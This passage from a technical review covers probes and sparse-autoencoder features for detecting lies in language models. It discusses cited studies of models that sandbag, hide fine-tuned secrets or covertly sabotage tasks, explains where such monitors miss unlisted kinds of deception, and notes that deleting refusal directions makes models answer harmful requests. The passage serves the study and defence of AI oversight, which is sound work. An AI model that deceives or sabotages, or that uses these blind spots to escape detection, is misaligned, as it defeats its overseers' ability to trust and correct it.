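| Instructed deception | A false answer | The prompt tells it to | – | – |
| Convincing game | A false claim about itself | The prompt asks it to convince the user | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Harm pressure, choice | A wrong answer to a hazardous question | The context is harmful | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| Harm pressure, knowledge | A denial that it knows the answer | The context is harmful | 0.14 | 0.13 |
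| Gender secret | A denial that it knows the user's gender | Fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Soft trigger | Deliberately poor answers | Fine-tuning, set off by certain phrases | – | – |

The probe works fairly well when the prompt asks for the lie, but it can do worse than guessing when the prompt doesn't. On wrong answers to hazardous questions, it is somewhat useful at the earlier layer, but at the later layer it ranks the lies below honest answers, even though the training data and the lies are the same. A builder who chose the later layer because it works best on the convincing game would therefore get the reversed ranking on these lies.

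According to Cooney and colleagues, the benchmark's own tests also found balanced accuracy near chance in many settings. But some of its labels are doubtful, since an automated check of Llama-3.3-70B's answers to the hazardous questions disagreed with 34% of the labels for lies and 13% of those for honest answers. A different problem with the fine-tuned models is that a model trained to deny something may have come to believe the denial.

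Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned 13 models to hide a behaviour or belief, and kept only lies where the truth was evident in the model's written reasoning. The Apollo probe's median AUROC fell from 0.91 on prompted lies to 0.75 on these lies, and its balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52, almost as low as guessing. The probe still ranked most of the lies above honest replies, but its threshold had been set on ordinary chat and no longer separated the two well. Adding more probes makes thresholds even harder to set.

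### The false-positive cost of several probes

Suppose a monitor runs 16 specific probes and flags a response if any of them fires. If each probe has a false positive rate of 1%, the monitor could flag up to 16% of honest responses. The simplest way to keep the total to at most 1% is to limit each probe's false positive rate to 1%/16, or 0.0625%. This works however the probes are correlated, because the chance that at least one fires is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

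If honest scores follow a normal distribution, a 1% rate puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the honest average, and a 0.0625% rate puts it at 3.23. To see what this costs, take the toy model of transfer with a shared component of length 3 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A general probe that points exactly along the shared direction gives every kind of dishonesty an average score of 3, so it catches

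Φ(3 − 2.33) = 75%

A specific probe also uses the component that belongs to its own kind. If that component has length b, the average score for this kind is √(3² + b²). The probe catches

Φ( √(9 + b²) − 3.23 )

which is 85% if b = 3 and 47% if b = 1. The break-even point is b = 2.5, where the specific component adds 0.9 to the average score and exactly pays for the stricter threshold. With four probes instead of 16, each could have a rate of 0.25%, and the break-even point would fall to about 1.8.

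Four probes might be enough in practice. The 16 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B fell into four groups, and in the group with white lies, evasion and forgery, the scores had an average correlation of 0.85. But these groups cut across the division between fabrication and omission, so a builder would have to find them by measuring scores instead of relying on a taxonomy.

Splitting the false positive budget evenly is also stricter than necessary when the probes' scores are correlated. In the toy model, the scores of two specific probes on honest responses have a correlation of 0.5 if b = 3 and 0.9 if b = 1. The probes often raise false alarms on the same responses, so fewer than 1% of honest responses trigger an alarm. It is better to run all the probes on honest data and choose a common threshold at which 1% of the responses trigger at least one alarm. *ReAP* (2026) describes a robot monitor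 that combines two alarms, and it likewise measures the combined false alarm rate instead of inferring it from the separate rates.

The table shows what each choice catches. An alarm from any of the 16 probes counts as a catch, so the figures for listed kinds are higher than they would be for the matched probe alone. The unlisted kind has the same shared component, and its specific component is perpendicular to all the others.

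| Monitor | Threshold | Listed kind caught | Unlisted kind caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| General probe | 2.33 | 75% | 75% |
| 16 probes, b = 3, budget split evenly | 3.23 | 87% | 57% |
| 16 probes, b = 3, common threshold | 3.15 | 89% | 60% |
| 16 probes, b = 1, budget split evenly | 3.23 | 59% | 57% |
| 16 probes, b = 1, common threshold | 2.80 | 75% | 73% |

When the kinds differ a lot, specific probes catch more of the listed kinds than a general probe does, but fewer of the unlisted ones. When the kinds differ little, using a common threshold removes almost all of the disadvantage of having 16 probes, but there is also no reason to use them instead of one general probe.

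These numbers depend on the assumptions that the builder knows every direction exactly, which favours both designs, and that the shared component is equally long in every kind. If an unlisted kind lacked the shared component, the general probe would catch only 1% of that kind's examples, the same as its false positive rate on honest text.

Very low false positive rates also require a lot of honest data. At 0.0625%, a probe fires on one honest response in 1,600, so a builder needs 16,000 honest responses to expect ten false alarms from each probe. With the common threshold, 1,000 are enough to expect ten in total.

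Small procedural details, such as how the threshold is set, can matter as much as the number of probes. When Cooney and colleagues repeated Apollo Research's work, they found that the released code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across responses, although the monitor scores each response by the average of its token scores. Setting the threshold from response averages instead reduced the share of role-play lies caught from 96% to 73%.

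### What happens to a kind nobody listed

A single probe trained on all known kinds of a concept is the natural design when the list of kinds is incomplete. It will catch an unlisted kind if training finds a component that the kinds share, but may miss it if the probe only combines several specific probes. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) reports some early success, with probes trained on many datasets being right about 70% of the time on types of task outside their training data.

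Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI (2026) tried this approach on a much larger scale in *Telling FIBS*. They built a dataset of 163,016 conversations in 28 families, including follow-up questions about earlier lies, deception games and false reports about tool use. Half of the conversations contain a statement that the model should know is false. They tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent does a task for a user while secretly pursuing another. Performance there was still improving with more training data when they reached the full dataset.

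The purely linear version averages the scores of separate probes on up to six layers. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 46% of the sabotage steps by the model Nemotron-3 Ultra but only 16% of those by Kimi K3, where its AUROC was 0.89. It transferred usefully to a new setting but was far from reliable.

Part of the transfer comes from how Hollinsworth and colleagues read the activations. After each step, they inserted the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "No" and "Yes". After secret sabotage, "No" is a plain false statement, which is the kind of dishonesty the probe was trained to detect. A similar question might turn an omission into a false statement too. But the dataset deliberately excludes statements that are true but misleading, so the results provide little evidence about omission or pragmatic distortion.

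The second design runs a set of specific probes and takes the highest score. A kind of dishonesty that has no probe of its own triggers an alarm only if it resembles one that does closely enough to pass the stricter threshold. One badly calibrated probe can also cause many false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that taking the highest score from several detectors of AI-generated images gave an accuracy of 72%, 23 points below a learned combination, because one detector had 396 false positives and all of them carried over to the combined score. The highest score still had an AUROC of 0.96, so most of the lost accuracy came from the threshold. Rescaling each probe's scores on the same honest responses before comparing them should prevent much of this loss.

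A drawback of combining linear probes' scores with logistic regression is that the result is just another linear probe, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. The builder would then have one general probe again, trained in two steps.

In the third design, a general probe decides which responses to flag, and specific probes then sort the flagged responses by kind. The general probe can use the whole 1% budget because the specific probes flag no additional responses. A response of an unlisted kind is as likely to be flagged as it would be with the general probe alone, and a reviewer may find it among the flagged responses that no specific probe matches.

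This works only if the specific probes cannot clear a response that the general probe has flagged. Luikham trained probes on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct using lies the model was instructed to tell, then tested them on lies it told without instruction in scenarios that gave it a reason to lie. The best probe for distinguishing honest from deceptive text had a balanced accuracy of 0.89. A classifier with three labels (fabrication, omission and honest) recognised 99.5% of the honest replies but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. The probe and the classifier were trained on different tokens, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, a monitor that let such a classifier overrule the general probe could miss many of the lies that the general probe had caught.

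Training in the other direction worked much better. Luikham's classifier trained on spontaneous lies identified 100% of the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions. Spontaneous lies, when available, seem to be the better training data for specific probes.

The third design can't catch a listed kind that the general probe misses. A compromise is to let the specific probes raise alarms too, with half the budget for the general probe and half for the 16 specific ones. In the toy model with b = 3, the general probe alone catches 66% of an unlisted kind, and each specific probe alone catches 79% of its own kind. The compromise is reasonable when a few known kinds would do serious harm and the list is probably incomplete.

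### Leaving one kind out of training

The builder can also test how a whole monitor would handle an unlisted kind by leaving out each listed kind in turn and measuring how much of it the monitor catches at the chosen false positive rate. The worst result is often more informative than the average.

The kind of example held out for testing must not influence any part of the monitor. *Escalate or Close* (2026) applies this rule to detectors of attacks on websites. Each test excludes one family of attacks from the training data, the recalibration and the setting of every threshold. For a dishonesty monitor, the rule should also cover the choice of layer and instructions. Natarajan and colleagues' best single probe would break this rule, because they chose it using examples from three of the test sets.

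Rescaling the activations can leak information too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tests probes for instructed lies on three other settings from Liars' Bench and standardises the activations in two ways. One uses averages and spreads from the training data, which are all that someone running a monitor has. The other uses those of the test data, only to check whether a change of scale explains a failure.

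Testing a probe on randomly held-out examples is too easy a test. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained linear probes to detect malicious prompts using 18 datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 when training and test examples came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each dataset was left out of training in turn and used for testing. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165. A classifier identified which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, so probes can easily learn the style of a dataset instead of the concept.

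Leaving a topic out of the training data isn't enough either. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, as the paper acknowledges, so the probe may have detected the template. To test transfer between kinds of dishonesty, the builder has to change how the model deceives, and preferably the data's format and source too.

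The test should also include a separate score for the missing kind, because a pooled AUROC can hide a failure on it. On Llama-3.3-70B, the detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* had an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.72 on spontaneous lies, depending on whether the model had written the responses.

Each design needs its own version of the test:

- **One general probe.** Retrain it without the missing kind. The builder can then compare it with the full version to see how much it relied on examples of that kind.
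- **A set of specific probes.** Remove the matched probe and any others that used the missing kind, then choose the threshold again. Keeping the old threshold would understate what the remaining probes can catch, because they no longer share the false positive budget with the missing ones.
- **A general probe followed by specific ones.** Leave the kind out of both stages. A lie counts as caught if the general probe flags it, and the builder also records which label the specific probes give it.

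If the general probe fails to detect the missing kind but a probe trained on that kind detects it in new data, the kind is a good candidate for a specific probe. If both fail, the problem is more likely to be the labels, the layer or the probe's linear form, and another probe of the same type won't help.

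## Replacing the single direction with a subspace or a nonlinear probe

A probe with several directions or a curved boundary can separate kinds of dishonesty that no single plane can. In published tests, though, such probes have mostly performed only slightly better than a linear probe trained on the same examples, and sometimes worse. Most failures on unfamiliar lies seem to come from training data that covers too few kinds of lies, which a more flexible probe doesn't fix.

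### Subspaces and cones

A subspace consists of all combinations of a few directions b₁, …, b_k, which we can take to be perpendicular and of length 1. Projecting an activation x onto the subspace replaces its thousands of entries with k numbers. A linear classifier on these numbers is still a linear probe, because

c₁(b₁ · x) + … + c_k(b_k · x) = (c₁b₁ + … + c_k b_k) · x

A linear probe restricted to a subspace therefore can't separate sets whose convex hulls meet. The restriction can only help training find a better direction, by ruling out worse ones.

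A different kind of boundary requires a nonlinear score, such as the squared length of the projection:

subspace score = (b₁ · x)² + … + (b_k · x)²

If we measure x from the honest average, this score is high for activations far from that average on either side. It can flag both boasting and sandbagging when honest self-reports fall between them. It also solves the exclusive-or problem, where a lie is a mismatch between a model's stated answer p and its internal answer q. Along the direction (1, −1), the score is proportional to (p − q)², which is 1 for both kinds of lie and 0 for both kinds of honest answer.

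A cone contains only the combinations in which no direction has a negative weight. The corresponding score ignores negative projections:

cone score = max(0, b₁ · x)² + … + max(0, b_k · x)²

The cone score suits a broad concept that is just the union of its subtypes. Suppose a fabrication is at (3, −3), an omission is at (−3, 3) and honest text is at (0, 0). No single plane can separate both lies from the honest text, because the honest text is halfway between them. With the two axes as directions, the cone score is 9 for both lies and 0 for the honest text. The subspace score also separates them, but it would flag honest text at (−3, −3), where the cone score is 0.

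Running several linear probes and flagging a response when any of them fires has a similar effect. Some set of probes can catch every lie in a finite dataset without false alarms if and only if no lie is inside the convex hull of the honest examples, since a plane can separate any lie outside the hull from all the honest examples.

A cone doesn't always need a nonlinear probe. If honest text is at the origin, a linear probe with weights b₁ + … + b_k gives every point in the cone a positive score, but it also adds up the noise from every direction. Suppose that each lie lies 3 units along one of five perpendicular directions, with a noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. With thresholds that flag 1% of honest text, the probes catch:

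| Score | Lies caught |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the sum of the five directions | 16% |
| Subspace score | 38% |
| Cone score | 49% |
| Highest of five linear scores | 55% |

These figures follow from the assumptions, which include knowing all five directions exactly. If the lies also had a shared component of length 3, a single linear probe along it would catch 75% of them. Unnecessary directions make the subspace score catch fewer lies, and with 50 such directions it would catch only about 8%.

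### Polynomial and neural probes

A quadratic probe adds a weighted sum of products of pairs of entries:

score = b + w · x + Σᵢ Σⱼ W_ij xᵢ xⱼ

Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 33.6 million distinct products of this kind. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, reduce the number of weights by building the extra terms from linear scores:

score = b + w · x + Σ_r λ_r (u_r · x)² + Σ_r μ_r (v_r · x)³ + …

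With 64 terms per power, as in their experiments, each power would need about 524,000 weights for Llama-3.3-70B. They train the powers one at a time, so a monitor can start with the linear part and compute the rest only when the result is uncertain.

A small neural network is more flexible still. With one hidden layer, its score is

score = c + Σ_h v_h max(0, w_h · x + b_h)

With enough hidden units, this can approximate any continuous boundary. A network with 256 hidden units would have about 2.1 million weights on Llama-3.3-70B.

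| Why a plane fails | Probes that can help |
|---|---|
| Honest text lies between two kinds of lie | Subspace score, quadratic, neural |
| The label is an exclusive or | Subspace score, quadratic, neural |
| The concept is a union of separate regions | Cone score, several linear probes, neural |
| Spread makes the hulls overlap, but the clouds of points stay apart | Quadratic for simple shapes, neural for others |
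| The clouds of points themselves overlap | None, without a different layer or more input |

In the eight-leaf tree on the parabola, no line could separate the omissions at (3, 9) and (4, 16) from the other leaves once each leaf was spread over a disc of radius 0.15. The quadratic score 36 − (y − 12.5)² does separate them, because it is positive everywhere in those two discs and negative everywhere in the others.

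### Refusal cones

Refusal is good evidence that a safety-relevant behaviour can involve more than one direction. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls whether a chat model refuses a harmful request. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues searched for cones of such directions. Adding any direction in such a cone to the activations should make the model refuse harmless requests, and deleting that direction should make the model answer harmful ones.

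Cones with up to five dimensions were found in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension increased. Larger Qwen2.5 models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller models did.

Perpendicular directions didn't necessarily correspond to separate mechanisms, since deleting one could weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore also looked for directions that barely affected each other. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting several of these at once overcame refusal more often than deleting one, and deleting four or more worked better than deleting the usual difference-of-means direction. This suggests that refusal has several partly independent mechanisms.

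The experiments tested control rather than detection, and a linear probe might still detect refusal well by adding the directions together. The results give a reason to check whether dishonesty also has several directions, but they don't show that a monitor needs a nonlinear probe.

### Four hypotheses about deception

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested whether Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters represent deception as one direction, a subspace or a cone. Kumar also tested whether probes instead merely detect entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token. In the main dataset, the model answers factual questions under instructions to be honest or to lie.

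To test the subspace hypothesis, Kumar reduced the activations to their k main directions of variation, called principal components, and trained a linear classifier on those. The table compares this classifier's AUROCs with those of probes trained on the full activations.

| Probe | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, 1 component | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| Linear, 5 components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
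| Linear, 50 components | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Linear, full activation | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Neural network | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

Kumar rejects the single-direction hypothesis partly because the first principal component performs badly on its own. But activations vary most along that component, and the direction of most variation needn't be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. The linear probe on the full activation also uses a single direction, and it is almost perfect. The table therefore shows that the signal is spread over several principal components, not that detecting it requires more than one direction.

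Poor transfer between datasets is better evidence against a universal direction. Even after retraining at the best layer for the target dataset, the AUROC gap was still 0.336 in the 12B model and 0.425 in the 27B model. However, Ying and colleagues warn that failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared direction.

The entropy explanation had little support. The correlation between entropy and the probes' scores was at most 0.454, and removing what entropy could explain lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004. In the abstract, Kumar draws no conclusion about the cone, but attributes the probes' fragility to narrow training data rather than to their design, because training on more varied writing styles restored near-perfect detection.

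The near-perfect scores may partly reflect whether the model was told to lie. In the main dataset, 29 to 41% of the replies labeled deceptive may not be lies, because the model sometimes answered correctly when told to lie. The dataset is also too easy to show whether a more flexible probe would help, since the neural network's AUROC was within 0.001 of the linear probe's on every model.

In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned one copy of each of five base models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones, then trained linear and neural probes to tell the copies' activations apart. The linear probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.9997, so here too a neural probe had almost no room to improve on them. On reworded questions, the linear direction's AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

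Zolfaghari's probes also compare two models instead of honest and dishonest replies from one. In a control experiment, probes could almost perfectly distinguish two model copies fine-tuned on random data unrelated to honesty. That signal pointed in a different direction from the one for honesty, but it may have made the main probes more confident.

### Linear and nonlinear probes on harder tests

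Moustafa and colleagues compared several kinds of probe on lies that differ from the training examples. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four Liars' Bench settings, for two layers of the Mistral model and one layer of Gemma-2-27B. Truth2D first projects each activation onto two directions, one for truth and one for whether a statement is affirmative or negated.

| Probe | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
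| Difference of means | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Truth2D | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Quadratic | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Linear, trained on part of each test setting | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The quadratic probe did worse than logistic regression on Mistral and better on Gemma. Most of its gain on Gemma came from lies in which the model denied knowing something, where the AUROC rose from 0.35 to 0.54, still close to chance. Truth2D helped most on Mistral's denials of knowing the user's gender, but it raised the AUROC there only from 0.56 to 0.61 at the later layer.

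Changing the training data made a far larger difference than changing the type of probe. The linear probes in the last row also used a follow-up question about deception. But other probes that used this question without training on the test settings averaged only 0.41 on Mistral and 0.51 on Gemma, so the question alone doesn't explain the gain.

Nonlinear probes have also brought small gains when trained on much more data. Oldfield and colleagues trained theirs on about 69,000 prompts to detect harmful requests, which is easier than detecting lies. The table gives the F1 scores of a linear probe and a fifth-degree polynomial, first on held-out prompts from the training set and then on the separate test set.

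| Model | Held-out: linear | Held-out: polynomial | Test: linear | Test: polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 97.83 | 98.34 | 88.03 | 88.86 |
| Qwen3-30B | 95.77 | 97.62 | 85.53 | 85.57 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.37 | 98.13 | 86.70 | 88.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.10 | 97.18 | 83.24 | 84.48 |

The polynomial scored higher in every comparison, but on Qwen3-30B its lead shrank from 1.85 points to 0.04. A neural network also beat the linear probe on that model's held-out prompts but did slightly worse on the test set.

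The strongest evidence for flexible probes comes from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who trained four types of probe on the same 153,000 conversations. In the sabotage tests, all four had AUROCs within 0.05 of each other on most of the larger models. On Kimi K3, however, the linear probe reached 0.89, a neural network reached 0.94, and the other two probes, which were more elaborate, reached 0.98.

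The linear probe (0.89) and the simple neural network (0.94) use the same single token at each layer, so only the difference between their scores isolates the effect of a nonlinear boundary. The more elaborate probes also combine information from many tokens and layers, which may explain much of their advantage. In another test, on answers that a hint had changed, they outperformed both the linear probe and the simple neural network.

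### Too few kinds in training

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) shows how a linear probe can fail even when a better one exists. Yoo and Skapars trained probes on role-play lies in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested them on lies about insider trading and on sandbagging. They then looked for a small set of the training data's principal components that would improve transfer.

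| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activation | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the target kind, top 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

A probe trained only on role-play almost matched one trained on the target lies when it used about 15 well-chosen components. All these probes are linear, so the original failure came from the choice of direction. Choosing components by how much the activations varied along them, or by how heavily the role-play probe relied on them, did not fix the failure.

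A builder can't use the selection that worked best, because it requires labelled lies of the target kind. As a practical alternative, Yoo and Skapars gave a language model examples from both ends of each component and asked it how well the contrast would generalise. This closed 78% of the gap to the best selection on insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. They tested one model and one training set, so it is unclear how reliable the method is.

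*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a more extreme example. It compares two groups of truth probes, one trained only on compliant contexts and the other on a mix of compliant and deceptive contexts. On deceptive answers, the compliant-only probes had AUROCs near zero at the final layer, while the mixed-context probes reached 1.000. This is likely because truth and the model's answer always agree in compliant contexts, so a probe trained only on those can learn to read either. In one comparison, two probes were both perfect on new compliant examples but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same deceptive ones.

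Training on more kinds of lies doesn't necessarily help. Moustafa and colleagues also trained logistic regression on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture of all three, and the mixture was not the best choice for any test setting. Training on omissions worked best for denied knowledge at both layers, which makes sense because denying knowledge also withholds something. Each training set had 1,000 added examples, so the mixture had only about a third as many of each kind, and the test settings may have resembled one kind much more than the others.

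### The risk of fitting accidents

Flexible probes can fit meaningless patterns more easily than linear ones. A quadratic probe is a linear probe on an activation's entries and their products, so Cover's formula applies to it with many more dimensions. For Llama-3.3-70B, the number of examples at which half of all labelings are separable rises from 16,386 with a linear probe to about 67 million with a quadratic one. An unrestricted quadratic probe could therefore fit random labels on any existing dataset of lies. Using fewer terms and penalising large weights makes this less likely, and Oldfield and colleagues expect nonlinear probes to need stronger penalties when data are scarce.

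Nonlinear probes can also mistake unfamiliar honest text for lies. Suppose the activations for lies fall 3 units on either side of the honest average, and a probe scores each activation by its squared distance from that average. Lies would then score 9. An honest reply on a new topic that shifts the activation by 5 units in either direction would score 25, so the probe would flag it too. A linear probe would make this mistake only if the shift were in the direction it flags.

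### Testing whether a linear boundary is the problem

To check whether a linear probe is too simple, a builder can hold out one kind of dishonesty and train a linear and a nonlinear probe on the other kinds. Both probes should use the same examples, layer and tokens, and be tuned with equal effort. The builder then tests both on new examples of the training kinds and of the held-out kind. Next, the builder replaces some of the training examples with examples of the held-out kind, keeping the total the same, then retrains both probes and repeats the comparison on new examples.

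| Result | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The nonlinear probe is clearly better on new examples of the training kinds | A plane can't fit the boundary | Try a nonlinear probe or several linear ones |
| Both do well on the training kinds but fail on the held-out kind, and the linear probe recovers when training includes it | Training covered too few kinds | Collect more kinds |
| The nonlinear probe is better on the training kinds but worse on the held-out kind | It has fitted accidents of the training data | Use the linear probe or a stronger penalty |
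| Both fail even when training includes the kind | The layer, tokens or labels are unsuitable | Change those first |

The comparison should use several random samples, since a gap of a few hundredths in AUROC can easily be noise. It should also include the share of lies caught at the monitor's intended false positive rate.

Detecting a boundary problem requires training one probe on all the kinds together, because separate linear probes can succeed on boasting and on sandbagging even when no single linear probe can detect both. The success of Yoo and Skapars's target-trained probes therefore doesn't prove that one plane could work for all their datasets. Ying and colleagues' joint probe is better evidence that one plane can be enough, because it worked well on all ten of their datasets, leaving little for a curved boundary to improve on those ten.

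## Using sparse autoencoder features for broad and narrow concepts

A sparse autoencoder finds directions, called features, in a model's activations without any labeled examples. Some features seem to detect lying, but less reliably than they first appear to. Training discourages features from firing together, so a feature for lies in general may not fire on a kind of lie that has its own feature. Newer designs reduce this problem, but in tests on deception, probes trained directly on activations have matched or outperformed probes trained on features. Features are more useful for finding kinds of dishonesty that nobody listed in advance.

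### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes how strongly each feature is present in the activation x:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The second half, the decoder, uses these strengths to rebuild the activation:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_n d_n + c

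Here wᵢ and bᵢ are the encoder's weights and constant for feature i, dᵢ is the feature's vector in the decoder, and c is another constant. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_n)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which keeps most features at zero. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each activation.

The encoder half of a feature is a linear probe with its threshold at zero. But the training text and the penalty determine what it detects, rather than labels. Researchers work out its meaning afterwards from the texts that activate it most strongly, and often ask a language model to write the description. The dictionary can be very large, such as the one Moustafa and colleagues used for Gemma-2-27B, which has 131,072 features for activations with 4,608 entries.

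### Why a general feature can miss specific cases

Suppose every lie adds a unit vector s to the activation, and a sycophantic lie also adds a perpendicular unit vector u. The obvious solution is one feature that reads and writes s and another that reads and writes u. The autoencoder can also include the general direction in the specific feature, so that the "sycophantic lie" feature writes s + u. The "lie" feature then reads s − u, which gives zero on a sycophantic lie because the two contributions cancel.

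| Text | Activation | Separate: "lie" | Separate: "sycophantic lie" | Absorbed: "lie" | Absorbed: "sycophantic lie" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Other lie | s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sycophantic lie | s + u | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both solutions rebuild every activation perfectly, but the second needs only one active feature for a sycophantic lie instead of two. If 1,000 texts include 40 sycophantic lies and 60 other lies, the total number of feature activations falls from 140 to 100. The "lie" feature then detects the 60 other lies but misses all 40 sycophantic ones.

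Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption and proved that the penalty favours it. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. The average penalty, leaving out the factor λ, is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where p₁₁ is the share of texts with both the general and the specific concept, and p₁₀ is the share with only the general one. In the example, this falls from 0.14 to 0.10 as δ rises from 0 to 1. The proof lets decoder vectors have any length. If they must all have length 1, the specific feature needs a strength of √2 to write s + u, so the penalty for a sycophantic lie falls from 2 to 1.41 instead of to 1. Absorption still pays.

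Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general direction vary in a toy model, the general feature's activation fell from 1.00 to 0.22 when the specific concept was present too, and to zero if the general direction was also slightly weaker than usual. In another test, where the specific concept appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general feature's activation fell only to 0.67. Sycophantic agreement is not always a lie, so absorption might be partial there too. A monitor with a threshold above zero could still miss those cases.

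In feature splitting, a related problem, several narrow features replace the general one. For example, an autoencoder might have features for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation. A monitor can handle this by flagging a response when any of the narrow features fires, if the builder has found them all. Absorption is harder to notice because the general feature still exists, and the texts that activate it most strongly all fit its label.

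The sparsity penalty can also make an autoencoder drop the narrow concepts. *HiPACE* (2026) studies texts in which k narrow concepts are active at once, each adding a specific component of length α to a shared direction. Keeping only the shared direction leaves a reconstruction error of kα² but uses k − 1 fewer active features. If each active feature adds λ to the loss, this gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). With two narrow concepts and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5, above which the autoencoder would detect dishonesty but could not tell its kinds apart.

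### Absorption in real models

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in the task of identifying a token's first letter, where the hierarchy is fully known. The token "short" always starts with S, so a feature for "short" falls under a feature for "starts with S". They tested hundreds of autoencoders, mostly from Gemma Scope, a public collection that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on Gemma-2-2B's activations and compared it with the autoencoder feature whose encoder weights were most similar to the probe's.

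No autoencoder matched the probes' average F1. One feature appeared to detect tokens starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", where a feature specific to that word fired instead. The "short" feature's decoder vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" feature sharply weakened the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the experimenters first removed the S direction from the feature, switching the feature off had no significant effect.

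To measure how common this is, they counted a token as absorbed if the probe classified it correctly, every main feature for the letter was inactive, and one other feature, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number that the probe classified correctly. The rate is conservative because it ignores partial absorption and cases where several features share the absorbed direction. Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser ones. In a later comparison, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) reported a rate of 0.49 for a standard autoencoder with an average of 40 active features.

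### What one feature can separate

A single feature, as defined above, has the same convex-hull limit as any linear probe. A larger dictionary offers more boundaries to choose from but doesn't remove this limit, though combining features sometimes overcomes it. In a synthetic dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, the best single feature for a concept surrounded by others had an F1 of 0.405, while requiring seven features to fire together raised the F1 to 0.887.

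A concept can also be easy to separate without having a matching feature. In another case, a plane could separate the concept, but no single feature matched that plane, and it took three features to raise the F1 from 0.475 to 0.996. Training a probe would have found the plane directly.

Zhang and colleagues also repeated the first-letter task with 36 autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. For each letter, they chose the most selective feature that fired on at least 70% of the tokens starting with that letter. Only 5% of these features closely matched their letter. The feature for B, for instance, also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to detect a B near the start of a token. They then compared 58,104 pairs of nested concepts, such as tokens starting with "st" and tokens starting with "s". In only 0.8% of pairs, the narrower concept's feature fired on a strict subset of the tokens that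 activated the broader concept's feature. In 39%, both concepts had the same feature.

Nearly all the absorbing features also fired on tokens that didn't start with the letter, so they overlapped with the letter concept rather than being subtypes of it. This complicates the usual account of absorption. A builder who looks for absorbed lies only among features labeled as kinds of lying could miss some that were absorbed by features with labels such as "praise" or "medical advice".

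In autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features, the general feature usually still had a positive score on the tokens it missed, but other features scored higher. A monitor that uses the score before this selection might catch many of the missed cases, probably with more false alarms.

### Building the hierarchy into the autoencoder

Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, make absorption costly. Bussmann and colleagues train several dictionaries at once, each containing all the features of the smaller ones. Every dictionary has to rebuild the activation on its own, and the loss adds up their errors:

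loss = |x − x̂₁|² + |x − x̂₂|² + … + |x − x̂_r|²

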